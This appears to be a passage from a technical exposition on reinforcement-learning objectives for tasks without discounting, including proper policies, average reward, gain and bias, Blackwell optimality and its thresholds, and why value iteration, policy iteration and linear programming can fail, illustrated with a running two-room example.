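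The bound doesn't hold when outcomes are random, because a proper policy can then revisit a state many times. Suppose a door opens with probability 1/1,000 on each attempt and every attempt costs 1. The agent needs 1,000 attempts on average, but the bound would be 1, because there is only one state besides the goal. Even with a penalty of 100, the agent would give up at once, although it would be certain to get through eventually if it kept trying. Restricting the penalty to dead ends avoids this mistake.

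The alternative to a penalty is to maximise the chance of success first and compare costs only among policies that tie for the highest chance. The rover then takes the long route, and would even if that route had a cost of five million or raised the chance of success by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

The first stage fits Blackwell's model. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a policy's value is its probability of success, which can't exceed 1. The planner still has to choose a policy that actually reaches the goal, since one that postpones the last step forever can look just as good when its actions are judged by V*. In the second stage, the planner has to leave out the costs that a stuck agent keeps incurring, for example by counting costs only until the agent enters a dead end. Otherwise, all the remaining policies would again tie at −∞.

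In a finite problem, a large enough penalty for failure leads to the same chance of success as maximising that chance first. Suppose the best chance of success exceeds the next best by g, and the expected costs of the policies differ by at most M. Any penalty above M/g then makes the best chance of success outweigh any saving in cost. For the rover, M/g is 490/0.01 = 49,000. A designer who would never trade success for cost can maximise the chance first and avoid estimating this threshold. A designer who would accept a risk of losing the rover that is one percentage point higher to save 490 steps has to choose a penalty that reflects how many steps avoiding a failure is worth.

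## What can an agent maximise if the task never ends?

A controller that balances a pole has no goal to reach, so the theory of proper policies doesn't apply to it. Discounting would keep its total finite, but the best policy might then depend on γ. Another option is to maximise the average reward per step, or gain. For a policy π and a starting state s, it is

g^π(s) = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × E[ r₁ + … + r_T ].

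If every reward lies between −R and R, their average does too, so the gain can't be infinite. In the two rooms with b = −1, an agent that circles for ever has a total reward after T steps of T/2 if T is even and T/2 + 1.5 if T is odd. The total grows without limit, but the average tends to 0.5.

Average reward also separates policies whose total rewards tie at +∞. A controller that always keeps the pole up earns 1 per step on average, while one that drops it immediately in half its runs earns 0.5. For the coin toss between a room that gives +1 per step and one that gives −1, the expected average reward is 0 if the coin is fair and 0.02 if the better room has a 51% chance.

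The average may still fail to exist if a policy changes with time. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, and the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. In a finite model, however, every stationary policy has an average. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) cites Puterman's textbook for the result that some deterministic stationary policy is best.

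### The cycle with the highest mean

When moves have no random outcomes, the best long-run average reward is the highest mean reward per step on any cycle the agent can reach. Any run of T moves through n states can be split into cycles and at most n − 1 leftover moves, whose effect on the average vanishes as T grows. The average over the cycles can't exceed the highest mean, and the agent attains that mean by going to the best cycle and staying on it.

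With b = −1, the cycle between the two rooms gives a mean reward of 0.5 per step. The exit leads to an end state where the agent stays and receives 0 per step. An agent that leaves at once has an average reward of 12/T after T steps, which tends to 0. This limit is the same for any finite exit reward, so no such reward is large enough to make an average-reward agent leave.

Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm finds the best mean without listing the cycles. Let D_k(v) be the best total on a route from the start to v with exactly k moves, or −∞ if there is no such route. As *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) states the formula for maximisation, the highest mean is

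λ = max over v of min over k < n of [ D_n(v) − D_k(v) ] / (n − k).

States with D_n(v) = −∞ are excluded, as are values of k with D_k(v) = −∞. Suppose the agent can also wait in B for a reward of 0. Including the end state, n = 3.

| Moves | Best total to A | Best total to B | Best total to the end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 1 | −∞ | 2 | −∞ |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

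For A, the quotients are (1 − 0)/3 = 1/3 and (1 − 1)/1 = 0, so the minimum is 0. For B, they are (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2 and (3 − 2)/1 = 1, so the minimum is 1/2. For the end state, the only quotient is 0, whatever the exit reward, because that reward cancels. The largest minimum is 1/2, which is the mean of the cycle between the rooms.

Subtracting λ from every reward lowers every quotient by λ, so the formula need only be proved for a graph whose best cycle has a mean of 0. No cycle then has a positive total, so a route with fewer than n moves attains the best total to each state v. D_n(v) cannot exceed this total, so at least one quotient for v is zero or negative. An agent can take a best route to the best cycle and keep going round it. The laps add 0 to its total, so it reaches each state along the way with the best possible total. For the state it occupies after exactly n moves, D_n therefore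 equals the best total, and no quotient is negative.

The best route with n moves to this state also contains a best cycle, since any route that long must revisit some state. In the example, the route is A, B, A, B. Karp's paper gave a simpler argument for extracting the cycle, but *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026) notes that the argument was wrong and that the error went undetected for four decades.

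The algorithm takes time of order n × m for n states and m moves. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) describes Eugene Lawler's alternative, which picks a number c, subtracts it from every reward and tests for a positive cycle. If there is one, the best mean is above c. Here c plays the same role as the step charge in goal problems.

### What the average leaves out

With b = −2, leaving collects 12 and circling collects nothing over a full lap, but both have a gain of 0. Adding or removing a finite amount of reward doesn't change the average over an endless run. Hutter illustrates this with an agent that is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, receiving (k − 1)/k if it does so at step k. An agent with m steps to live should wait until step m. In the limit as m grows, this policy waits for ever and collects nothing. Every policy in this example has an average reward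 of 0.

The bias of a policy measures differences in total reward that the gain, a long-run average, leaves out. The bias h(s) is the expected reward minus the gain, summed over all steps starting from state s. If the running total keeps oscillating, h(s) is the long-run average of that total.

When b = −1 and the agent circles from room A, the rewards differ from the gain by 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and so on. The running totals of these differences are 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, …, which average 0.75. From B the running totals are −1.5, 0, −1.5, 0, …, which average −0.75. Starting in A is therefore worth 1.5 more than starting in B, although the gain is the same. For an agent that leaves at once, the gain is 0 and the bias is the total reward, which is 12 from A and 10 from B.

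A policy is bias optimal if it has the highest gain and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias. With b = −2, circling and leaving have the same gain, but from A circling has a bias of 1 and leaving has a bias of 12, so leaving is bias optimal. With b = −1, circling has the higher gain, so the bias doesn't affect the choice. Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found that several learning algorithms provably maximise the gain but that none of them reliably finds the bias-optimal policies.

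### Gain and bias inside discounted value

The discounted value of a stationary policy in a finite model contains both quantities:

V_γ(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + a term that goes to 0 as γ → 1.

To derive this, let x_t be the expected reward at step t minus g(s), and let S_t = x₁ + … + x_t. The constant part g(s) has a discounted total of g(s)/(1 − γ). For the rest, substitute x_t = S_t − S_{t−1} and collect the terms in each S_t:

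x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + … = (1 − γ) × (S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + …).

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the running totals. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread more evenly over a longer stretch, so the weighted average approaches the ordinary long-run average of the running totals, which is the bias.

From A with b = −1, the running totals 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, … have a weighted average of 1.5/(1 + γ), so circling is worth exactly

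0.5/(1 − γ) + 1.5/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.99, the gain and bias terms alone give 50 + 0.75 = 50.75, while the exact value is about 50.754. At γ = 0.9, they give 5.75, while the exact value is 5.79.

The expansion also shows roughly when a discounted agent switches from leaving to circling. Leaving is worth about 12 when γ is near 1, so circling is better roughly when 0.5/(1 − γ) + 0.75 exceeds 12, or when γ is above 0.956. The exact break-even point is 0.954. In general, a policy with a higher gain and a lower bias becomes better than the other policy when 1 − γ is close to the difference in gain divided by the difference in bias. A larger exit reward raises the bias of leaving and moves the break-even γ closer to 1, but it always stays below 1.

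### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a stationary policy, now called Blackwell optimal, that is optimal for all discount factors γ sufficiently close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. Under a stationary policy, the discounted values solve a system of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either always 0 or 0 for only finitely many γ. Because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, there is a largest γ at which any two of them change order, and above it their ranking stays the same.

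*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that the discount factors from 0 to 1 fall into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy. The two rooms with b = −1 have two segments, because the agent leaves when the discount factor is below about 0.954 and circles when it is above. Circling is therefore Blackwell optimal.

By the expansion, a Blackwell-optimal policy must have the best gain and, among policies with that gain, the best bias. If policies still tie, the terms in 1 − γ, (1 − γ)² and so on decide between them, in that order. For the robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze, a route of t steps has a value of γᵗ⁻¹, or about 1 − (t − 1)(1 − γ). All policies that are certain to escape have gain 0 and bias 1, but the one with the shortest route has the highest term in 1 − γ. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted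 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same property for language models, aiming to make their reasoning as short as possible while keeping accuracy at its maximum.

The required discount factor γ can be extremely close to 1. Suppose the rover from the previous section earns 1 for crossing the slope and nothing otherwise. The long route takes 500 steps and has a 91% chance of success, while the short one takes 10 steps and has a 90% chance. The long route is better only if γ⁴⁹⁰ exceeds 0.90/0.91, which requires γ to be above about 0.99998.

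### How close to 1 is close enough?

A planner that knew the threshold could solve one discounted problem with a discount factor γ above it and obtain a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the threshold needs a careful definition. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions, worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is Blackwell optimal, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth 1, so a planner that used this γ might return the third action, which is worse for every larger γ. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the value of γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which is 3/4 in this example. They also show that the better of two policies can change any number of times as γ increases towards this value.

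The threshold can be bounded for any finite MDP with rational data. The threshold and 1 are both roots of a polynomial whose coefficients can be scaled to whole numbers. The polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients limit how close two different roots can be, and therefore how close the threshold can be to 1. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) obtains better bounds with stronger root-separation results. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) compares only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients.

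For the two rooms, with three states, whole-number rewards of at most 10 in size and no chance, the formulas give the following.

| Bound | Discount factor that is certain to be high enough |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 1 − 4 × 10⁻²² |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 0.9998 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.9959 |
| Exact threshold | 0.954 |

Random transitions can make a very high threshold for γ unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem in which waiting gives a reward of 0 and starting a climb gives −1. Each step of the climb succeeds with probability 1/M, a failure returns the agent to the start, and the top gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent should always climb if γ is high enough. With M = 10 and five states, the threshold is about 0.9999, and each additional state makes the gap between the threshold and 1 ten times smaller. Their general upper bound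 contains the same factor Mⁿ⁻¹, and this example shows that no better proof could remove it.

For deterministic problems, the known upper and lower bounds on the threshold still differ. With rewards of fixed size, Gaubert and colleagues show that the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is at most of order √n × log n, but in the hardest known examples it reaches only (n log n)^(1/3). A lower discount factor is enough for an agent that needs the best average but not the best bias. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson that any discount factor above 1 − 1/(8Wn³) is enough in deterministic problems with whole-number rewards of size at most W.

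These bounds matter because the guaranteed running times of standard methods such as policy iteration grow with 1/(1 − γ), but the running time of linear programming depends on the number of digits needed to write γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to obtain a polynomial-time method for Blackwell-optimal policies, even though their bound is very conservative. Allamigeon and colleagues say it is an open question whether a polynomial-time method exists for two-player games.

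### When the best average depends on the start

If room B has a trapdoor to the cellar, and the cellar gives a reward of 1 per step, the best average reward from A is 1, because the agent can go to the cellar and stay there. From the end state, the best average is 0. The best average therefore depends on the state the agent is in, and an agent must first avoid moves that reduce the average it can still attain.

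Many papers exclude such cases. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that researchers typically assume a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The best average reward is then the same from every starting state, because the agent can travel to the best cycle first and the journey doesn't affect the average. The two rooms with an exit don't meet this assumption. Hutter objects that the real world doesn't either, because some losses, such as losing an arm, are irreversible. Another assumption, unichain, requires every policy to have only one group of recurrent states. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking it is NP-hard (no known method does so efficiently in general), even when the planner knows the model completely.

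The gain can also jump when a policy hardly changes. With b = −1, an agent that leaves B with probability p on each visit has a gain of 0 for every p > 0, because it is certain to leave eventually. At p = 0 the gain is 0.5. At p = 0.001 the agent makes 999 laps and collects a total reward of 1,011 on average, yet its gain is the same as if it left at once.

### Periodic cycles

Value iteration repeats the undiscounted Bellman update, and n updates starting from zeros give the best total over n steps. A cycle can prevent this total minus n times the gain from converging. In the two rooms with b = −1, the best totals from A with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 steps left are 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14. Subtracting 0.5 per step leaves 11, 10.5, 11, 10.5 and 11. The increase from one update to the next alternates between 0 and 1, so a planner that estimates the gain from the latest increase never gets 0.5. The increase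 alternates because an agent that starts in A can leave B only on an even-numbered step. Adding one step to an even number of steps therefore leaves its best total unchanged, and adding a second allows another lap, worth 1.

Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, found the exact condition under which value iteration settles from every set of starting values. There must be an aperiodic best-gain policy, possibly a randomised one, and every state that is recurrent under at least one best-gain policy must also be recurrent under this one. Suppose the agent can also wait in B for a reward of 0.5, which equals the gain. A policy that randomly mixes waiting with circling is aperiodic and has the same average reward. From the second update on, the totals minus n/2 then stay at 11 for A and 9.5 for B.

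Without such a policy, the differences still repeat in the long run. Schweitzer and Federgruen prove that, for some whole number d, every d-th update settles. For the two rooms d is 2, so dividing the increase over two updates by 2 gives the correct gain of 0.5. A planner that ignores this repetition may misjudge the gain and also choose a worse policy. Schweitzer and Federgruen cite an example in which, even after many updates, the actions that attain the maximum don't form a policy with the best gain.

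### Discounted or average reward?

Researchers disagree about which objective suits a continuing task. Mahadevan considers average reward more appropriate for cyclical tasks, and *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) still recommends it where the best policy passes through the same states repeatedly. The designer of such a task often has no reason to prefer one discount factor γ to another. Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that in some applications γ serves only to help the algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. Any fixed γ also limits how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.95, half the total weight falls on about the next 14 steps. Hutter points out that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that every fixed horizon is too short for some task.

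Supporters of discounting can answer that a preference for earlier rewards is legitimate. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the discount factor as part of the objective. On this view, an agent that takes the exit reward of 10 instead of circling has made no error. Discounting needs no assumption about which states the agent can reach, and the discounted value changes continuously with the policy. It also counts the finite gains that average reward leaves out.

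The practical evidence is about which objective is easier to optimise. The 2025 thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that learning with neural networks is generally much more stable with γ below 1, even when the true objective has no discounting. This supports discounting as a method, but it doesn't show that the discounted total is what the designer wants. In Mahadevan's experiments on a grid world and a simulated robot task, by contrast, careful tuning enabled R-learning, an average-reward method, to outperform Q-learning, its discounted counterpart. However, R-learning was sensitive to how the agent explored and could get stuck in inferior cycles.

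Recent theory also favours neither discounted nor average reward. According to *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026), many analyses of average reward borrow techniques from discounted problems, using the fact that (1 − γ) times the best discounted value tends to the best average as γ approaches 1. But average reward can be the easier objective. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds under either objective, even in deterministic problems. If the rewards are small non-negative whole numbers, it always finishes in polynomial time for average reward, but the number of rounds can still grow faster than any polynomial for discounted reward.

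Hutter offers a compromise in which the agent looks further ahead as time passes. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight always lies within the next k steps, so the horizon grows in proportion to the time elapsed. Hutter proves that, for any bounded rewards and any decreasing weights with a finite sum, the long-run average reward equals the limit of the normalised future value if both exist. With a constant discount factor γ, the normalised future value may not converge. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average is 1/2, but the normalised future value keeps switching between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ).

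The average-reward and discounted objectives favour the same behaviour if the task restarts at random. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that if the agent returns to the start with probability 1 − γ after each step, its average reward is exactly (1 − γ) times the discounted value of the original task. Suppose the two-room task restarts in A with a 10% chance after each step, including after the agent has left. Leaving at once earns 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 per step, while circling earns about 0.58. An average-reward agent now takes the exit because it can collect the exit reward again after every restart.

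## What goes wrong in planning?

A planner is given the rewards and transition probabilities and must compute a best policy from them. The three standard methods are value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. All three try to solve the Bellman equation, so they can go wrong when it has no finite solution or more than one. Both cases occur in the two rooms when rewards are not discounted.

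### No solution to find

With b = −1, if value iteration starts from zeros, then after n sweeps (updates of every state) the value of each state is the best total reward obtainable from that state in n steps. From the second sweep on, the values rise by 1 every two sweeps. After 1,000 sweeps the value of A is 511 and still rising.

A better implementation would not help. Bertsekas and Yu prove that no finite list of values solves the Bellman equation if a proper policy exists but the best value is infinite. Suppose a finite list W did, and choose e so that W is at least −e in every state. N updates leave W unchanged and turn a list with −e in every state into the best N-step totals minus e. Raising the starting values never lowers the result, so the best N-step total is at most W + e for every N. With b = −1, this total grows without limit as N increases, so W cannot exist.

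Policy iteration alternates between computing the values of the current policy, by solving one linear equation per state, and switching each state to the action that looks best under those values. If it starts with leaving, the values are 12 for A and 10 for B. Going back from B to A then looks better, at −1 + 12 = 11, so the method switches to circling. The equations for circling are V(A) = 2 + V(B) and V(B) = −1 + V(A). Substituting one into the other gives 0 = 1, so the method cannot evaluate the new policy.

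The linear program over values minimises V(A) + V(B) subject to one constraint per action:

V(A) ≥ 2 + V(B), V(B) ≥ −1 + V(A), V(B) ≥ 10.

Adding the first two constraints gives 0 ≥ 1, so no point satisfies all three. This failure is more useful than the other two because the contradictory constraints correspond exactly to the moves in the profitable cycle, whereas value iteration only keeps running.

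Policy iteration can also fail when the objective is well posed. With b = −3, the equations for circling again contradict each other (0 = −1), so a planner that starts from this policy gets stuck immediately. Bertsekas and Yu note that the first policy should be proper. Under the assumptions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, all later policies are then proper too. If the planner starts with the policy of leaving, going back is worth −3 + 12 = 9, which is less than the 10 from leaving, so the method stops with the right answer.

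### Too many solutions

When b = −2, any value of at least 10 for B, with A two higher, solves the Bellman equation. If value iteration starts at 52 for A and 50 for B, no sweep changes them. Some other starting values never converge. From 0 for A and 50 for B, the values become 52 and 10, then 12 and 50, then 52 and 10 again. The error of 40 moves back and forth between the rooms forever because there is no discount factor to shrink it.

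Starting from low values avoids this. Bertsekas and Yu prove that if a proper policy exists and the best value is finite, value iteration converges to V̂, the best value that proper policies can achieve, from any initial values that are nowhere above V̂. Starting from zeros, the values of the two rooms reach 12 and 10 after two sweeps. A planner that doesn't know V̂ can start from the values of any proper policy, which are never above V̂. Guillot and Stauffer start this way in their convergence proof and show that a proper policy is easy to find by searching back from the goal.

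If all rewards are zero or negative, the initial values can also determine which of two meaningful answers the planner reaches. Bertsekas shows that value iteration can converge to either V* or V̂. In the one-room example with a reward of 0 for waiting and −5 for leaving, value iteration that starts at 0 stays there, which is the value of waiting for ever. If it starts at −20, it moves to −5, the value of leaving. If it starts at −3, it stays at −3, which is not the value of either choice.

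Ties cause similar trouble in policy iteration. With b = −2, the leaving policy has value 12 at A and 10 at B, so going back from B is worth −2 + 12 = 10, the same as leaving. If the planner switches on a tie, it adopts the circling policy, whose two value equations are equivalent and so have infinitely many solutions. A solver may report an error or return any one of them. If the planner instead uses the lower limit of the running total, circling is worth 0 from A and −2 from B. Leaving is then better, so the planner switches back, and it can alternate between the two policies forever.

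Guillot and Stauffer therefore change an action only if the new one is strictly better. When moves have no random outcomes, we can show as follows that this keeps the policy proper. Let the gain of a move from s to s′ be r + V(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of the current proper policy. The gain is 0 for every kept move and positive for every changed one. The V terms cancel around a cycle, so the gains add up to the cycle value. If the new policy had a cycle away from the goal, that cycle would contain a changed move, because the old policy had no such cycle. Its value would then be positive, which the assumptions exclude. Guillot and Stauffer extend this argument to transition cycles and prove that policy iteration finishes after finitely many rounds, though possibly exponentially many.

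The same rule gives the wrong answer if the agent may stay for ever and the exit reward is −5. The leaving policy then has values −3 and −5, and going back ties at −5. The planner therefore keeps the leaving policy, although circling is worth 0 from A under the lower limit. So neither tie-breaking rule works for both tasks.

Linear programming handles the false solutions better. With b = −2, its constraints allow exactly the pairs with V(B) ≥ 10 and V(A) = V(B) + 2, and minimising V(A) + V(B) gives V(B) = 10 and V(A) = 12. With an exit reward of −5, it gives V(B) = −5 and V(A) = −3, so it too finds the best proper policy. However, Guillot and Stauffer note that planners usually prefer value iteration or policy iteration for medium-sized problems and need approximations for large ones.

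### The right values can still give the wrong policy

Even a planner that has found the values 12 and 10 may fail to leave. Both actions in B are worth 10, so a greedy planner, which picks any action with the highest value, may go back every time. It then never collects the 10 that going back was supposed to lead to.

Guillot and Stauffer fix this last step. The planner keeps every action that attains the maximum and deletes the others. It then searches backwards from the goal and gives each state an action that may bring the agent closer. From B, the agent reaches the goal in one move by taking the exit and in three by going back, so the planner chooses the exit. Choosing at random among the tied actions also works, because the agent eventually leaves and still collects 12 from A. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but it needs exact values. If rounding puts A at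 12.0001, going back appears strictly better and the planner deletes the exit.

### Small changes do not prove convergence

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes the usual rule for ending value iteration, which is to stop when the values change by less than the desired accuracy ε between sweeps. According to the paper, PRISM and Storm, two programs that check the properties of probabilistic systems, use value iteration by default.

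With discounting, this rule is easy to justify. If the last sweep changed no value by more than d, the remaining error is at most γd/(1 − γ), because each further sweep changes the values by at most γ times as much as the one before. At γ = 0.99 and d = 10⁻⁶, the error is at most about 0.0001.

Without discounting, the error can be large even when the change is just as small. Suppose an agent is in a room whose door opens with probability one in ten million on each attempt. Opening it gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while a failed attempt gives 0 and leaves the agent in the room. The agent is certain to get out eventually, so the room is worth 1. Value iteration from zero gives 10⁻⁷ after the first sweep. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the planner stops there, with an error of almost 1. Given a choice between entering this room and a sure reward of 0.5, it would take the 0.5.

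The expected duration of the task explains the error. Suppose the current values V are nowhere above V̂, and the next sweep would raise no value by more than d. Under the best proper policy, the shortfall V̂(s) − V(s) is then at most d plus the expected shortfall at the next state. Applying this at every step until the goal gives

V̂(s) − V(s) ≤ d × (expected number of steps to the goal from s).

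Bertsekas and Yu prove a bound of this kind. For the door, d is 10⁻⁷ at the start and the expected number of steps is ten million, so the bound is 1, which is exactly the error of the initial value 0. The bound is hard to use because the time the best policy takes is unknown until the planner has found that policy.

The usual stopping rule can even miss an infinite value. If b is −2 + 10⁻⁷, each lap adds 10⁻⁷ to the total, so the best total is infinite. Value iteration from zeros reaches 12 and 10 after two sweeps. The third sweep changes B by only 10⁻⁷, so the planner stops and reports 12 and 10.

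### A charge that shrinks to zero

The repairs below assume that the best value is finite, so they handle zero cycles and slow exits but not the case b = −1. If it is unclear whether the best value is finite, the planner should first test for positive cycles.

Subtracting a small δ from the reward at each step, as Bertsekas and Yu do, makes the total reward of every zero cycle negative and also gives an algorithm. With this change and b = −2 in the two rooms, the Bellman equation has only one solution, 12 − 2δ for A and 10 − δ for B. If we start from the false values 52 and 50, each sweep now lowers both by δ until B reaches its correct value.

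| Charge δ | Value of A | Value of B | Sweeps from the false start | Sweeps from zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 402 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11.98 | 9.99 | 4,002 | 2 |

A smaller penalty gives more accurate values, but the planner takes more sweeps to correct wrong initial values. It also makes the usual stopping rule less reliable. For example, a planner with a stopping threshold of ε = 0.1 and a penalty of δ = 0.01 would accept the wrong initial values after one sweep.

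For policy iteration, Bertsekas and Yu reduce the charge from round to round:

1. Start with a proper policy and a positive charge δ.
2. Compute the policy's values with the charge on every step.
3. In each state, pick the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected value at the next state.
4. Reduce δ and repeat, letting it approach 0.

In step 3, leaving room B is worth 10 and going back is worth −2 + (12 − 2δ) = 10 − 2δ, so the charge breaks the tie in favour of leaving. It also makes the loss from improper policies infinite again, so every new policy is proper.

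The policies' values converge to V̂. With finitely many actions, every policy from some round onwards is a best proper one, but we can't tell from the method which round that is, and Bertsekas and Yu say that its complexity is unknown. For a single starting state, a simple bound gives a charge that is small enough. If the best proper policy takes N steps on average and beats every worse one by at least g, any δ below g/N keeps it ahead, because the charge lowers its value by δN, which is less than g. Suppose A has a second exit with a reward of 11. Leaving through B is better by 1 and takes two steps, so any charge below 0.5 is safe, although the choice changes only when δ exceeds 1.

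The charge always leads to V̂. Bertsekas and Yu offer another method, which finds V* when no reward is positive and the agent may legitimately never finish. It merges all states with a best value of 0 into the goal. To find them, the planner starts with every state that has a zero-reward action, then repeatedly deletes each state where every such action might lead outside the remaining set. With n states and m state-action pairs, this takes at most n rounds and time of order n × m. In the room where waiting brings 0 and leaving brings −5, the planner merges the room into the goal and gives it a value of 0. Every improper policy in the reduced problem loses without limit, so if V* is finite, value iteration finds it from any starting values.

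### Merging end components

Another repair removes the cycles. The agent can stay in an end component for ever, so wrong values for its states can be consistent with one another. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) defines the standard construction, which replaces each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) with a single state and keeps the transitions between components.

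To find the maximal end components, a planner divides the graph into groups of states that can all reach each other and deletes every action that might lead out of its group. Deleting actions may break up a group, so the planner repeats both steps until nothing changes. It then merges each group that still has actions into a single state, and gives that state only the actions that can leave the group.

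Suppose both moves between the two rooms have a reward of 0. The rooms then form one state whose only action is the exit, and the Bellman equation becomes V = 10. The planner can translate the exit back into a policy of going to B and leaving. If the moves instead have rewards of 2 and −2, the planner must also record that A is worth 2 more than B.

Merging assumes that the agent can move around the component without gaining or losing anything overall. According to *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025), an MDP has a finite value exactly when no action inside an end component gives a reward. This is correct if rewards are never negative, but with b = −3 the two rooms have a finite value even though the trip from B to A and back has a total reward of −1. Merging them would treat that trip as worth 0. A planner with negative rewards should therefore merge only the parts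 where every cycle is worth 0. If the agent may also stay forever, the merged state needs an extra action that ends the task with a reward of 0.

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof that merging works when the task is to reach a goal. The proof sorts the states into levels. Level 0 holds the end components that the agent cannot leave, such as the goal. Each higher level holds the states in which every action has some chance of leading to a lower level. Before merging, neither room has a level, because A's only action leads to B, and B has an action that leads only to A. After merging, the combined state is on level 1.

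Once every state has a level, every policy reaches the end with probability 1. If there are I levels above level 0 and every possible transition has a probability of at least p, the agent reaches the end from any state within I steps with a probability of at least pᴵ, whatever its policy. The update is therefore a contraction again. Merging guarantees convergence, but convergence may be slow because pᴵ may be tiny.

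Finding all the components in advance requires the whole graph. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that a planner can instead merge components gradually, in the part of the state space it explores.

### Finding and eliminating traps

Heuristic search also avoids examining the whole graph. It begins with optimistic estimates and updates only states that a policy based on them might visit. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011), in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, point out that two established algorithms of this kind, LAO* and LRTDP, may fail to reach the best values when the problem falls outside the usual assumptions. Their method, FRET (find, revise, eliminate traps), adds a step that looks for the cause:

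1. Search from the start state, updating visited states until their values satisfy the Bellman equation.
2. Draw the graph of all the actions that attain the maximum, including ties.
3. Look for a trap, which is a group of states in this graph that the agent can circulate in but not leave, and that does not contain the goal.
4. If some other action leads out of the trap, merge its states and keep only the actions that can leave. If none does, treat it as a dead end.
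5. Search again, and stop when no traps remain.

Suppose the initial estimates are 50 for both rooms in the example with free moves. The search changes nothing, since these values already solve the Bellman equation. Going back appears to be the best action in B, worth 50, so the graph contains only the moves from A to B and from B to A. FRET identifies this loop as a trap, merges the rooms and keeps the exit. The next search lowers the value to 10 and finds no more traps.

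FRET uses false values to decide where to look. None of its initial estimates can be too low, because a low estimate could keep the search away from a good route. It may also have to repeat a complete search several times, since removing one trap can reveal another. Even without traps, a tie between actions can keep the agent circling, so the planner still has to choose actions that lead to the goal. Kolobov and colleagues report that FRET was much more efficient than value iteration in preliminary experiments.

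### Damping

*Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* proves convergence for damped iteration, a method that doesn't require merging states. Damped iteration reduces all values towards zero on every sweep, by amounts that shrink over time. In a simple version, the planner multiplies the values by k/(k + 1) after sweep k. If moves between the rooms are free and the values wrongly start at 50, they fall to 25, 16.7, 12.5 and 10 in the first four sweeps. They then drop below 10, but the exit brings them back up. After 99 sweeps, A is at 9.8 and B at 9.9.

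Damping works because it gradually removes any value that only a cycle supports, while the exit keeps restoring the true value. In this example the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/(k + 1), whereas merging gives the exact answer at once. But the paper proves that damping also works when the planner has only a sequence of approximate models that approach the true one. Merging is less suitable in that case, because an approximate model may omit a rare transition and so contain an end component that the true model lacks.

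### Bounds from below and above

Interval iteration replaces value iteration's usual stopping rule with one that guarantees accuracy. It runs value iteration twice, once from lower bounds on the true values and once from upper bounds. The true value always lies between the two results, so the planner can stop when they differ by less than ε. For the probability of reaching a goal, 0 and 1 are safe starting values. For total rewards, the planner first has to find an upper bound.

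If end components remain, the lower and upper bounds may never meet. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) explains that iteration from above converges to the largest solution of the equation for reaching the goal, which can differ from the true value when there are end components. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* reports that the upper bound often stays at the trivial value of 1. In the two-room example with b = −2, removing the move back from B, as Baier and colleagues' method does, lets the upper bound fall.

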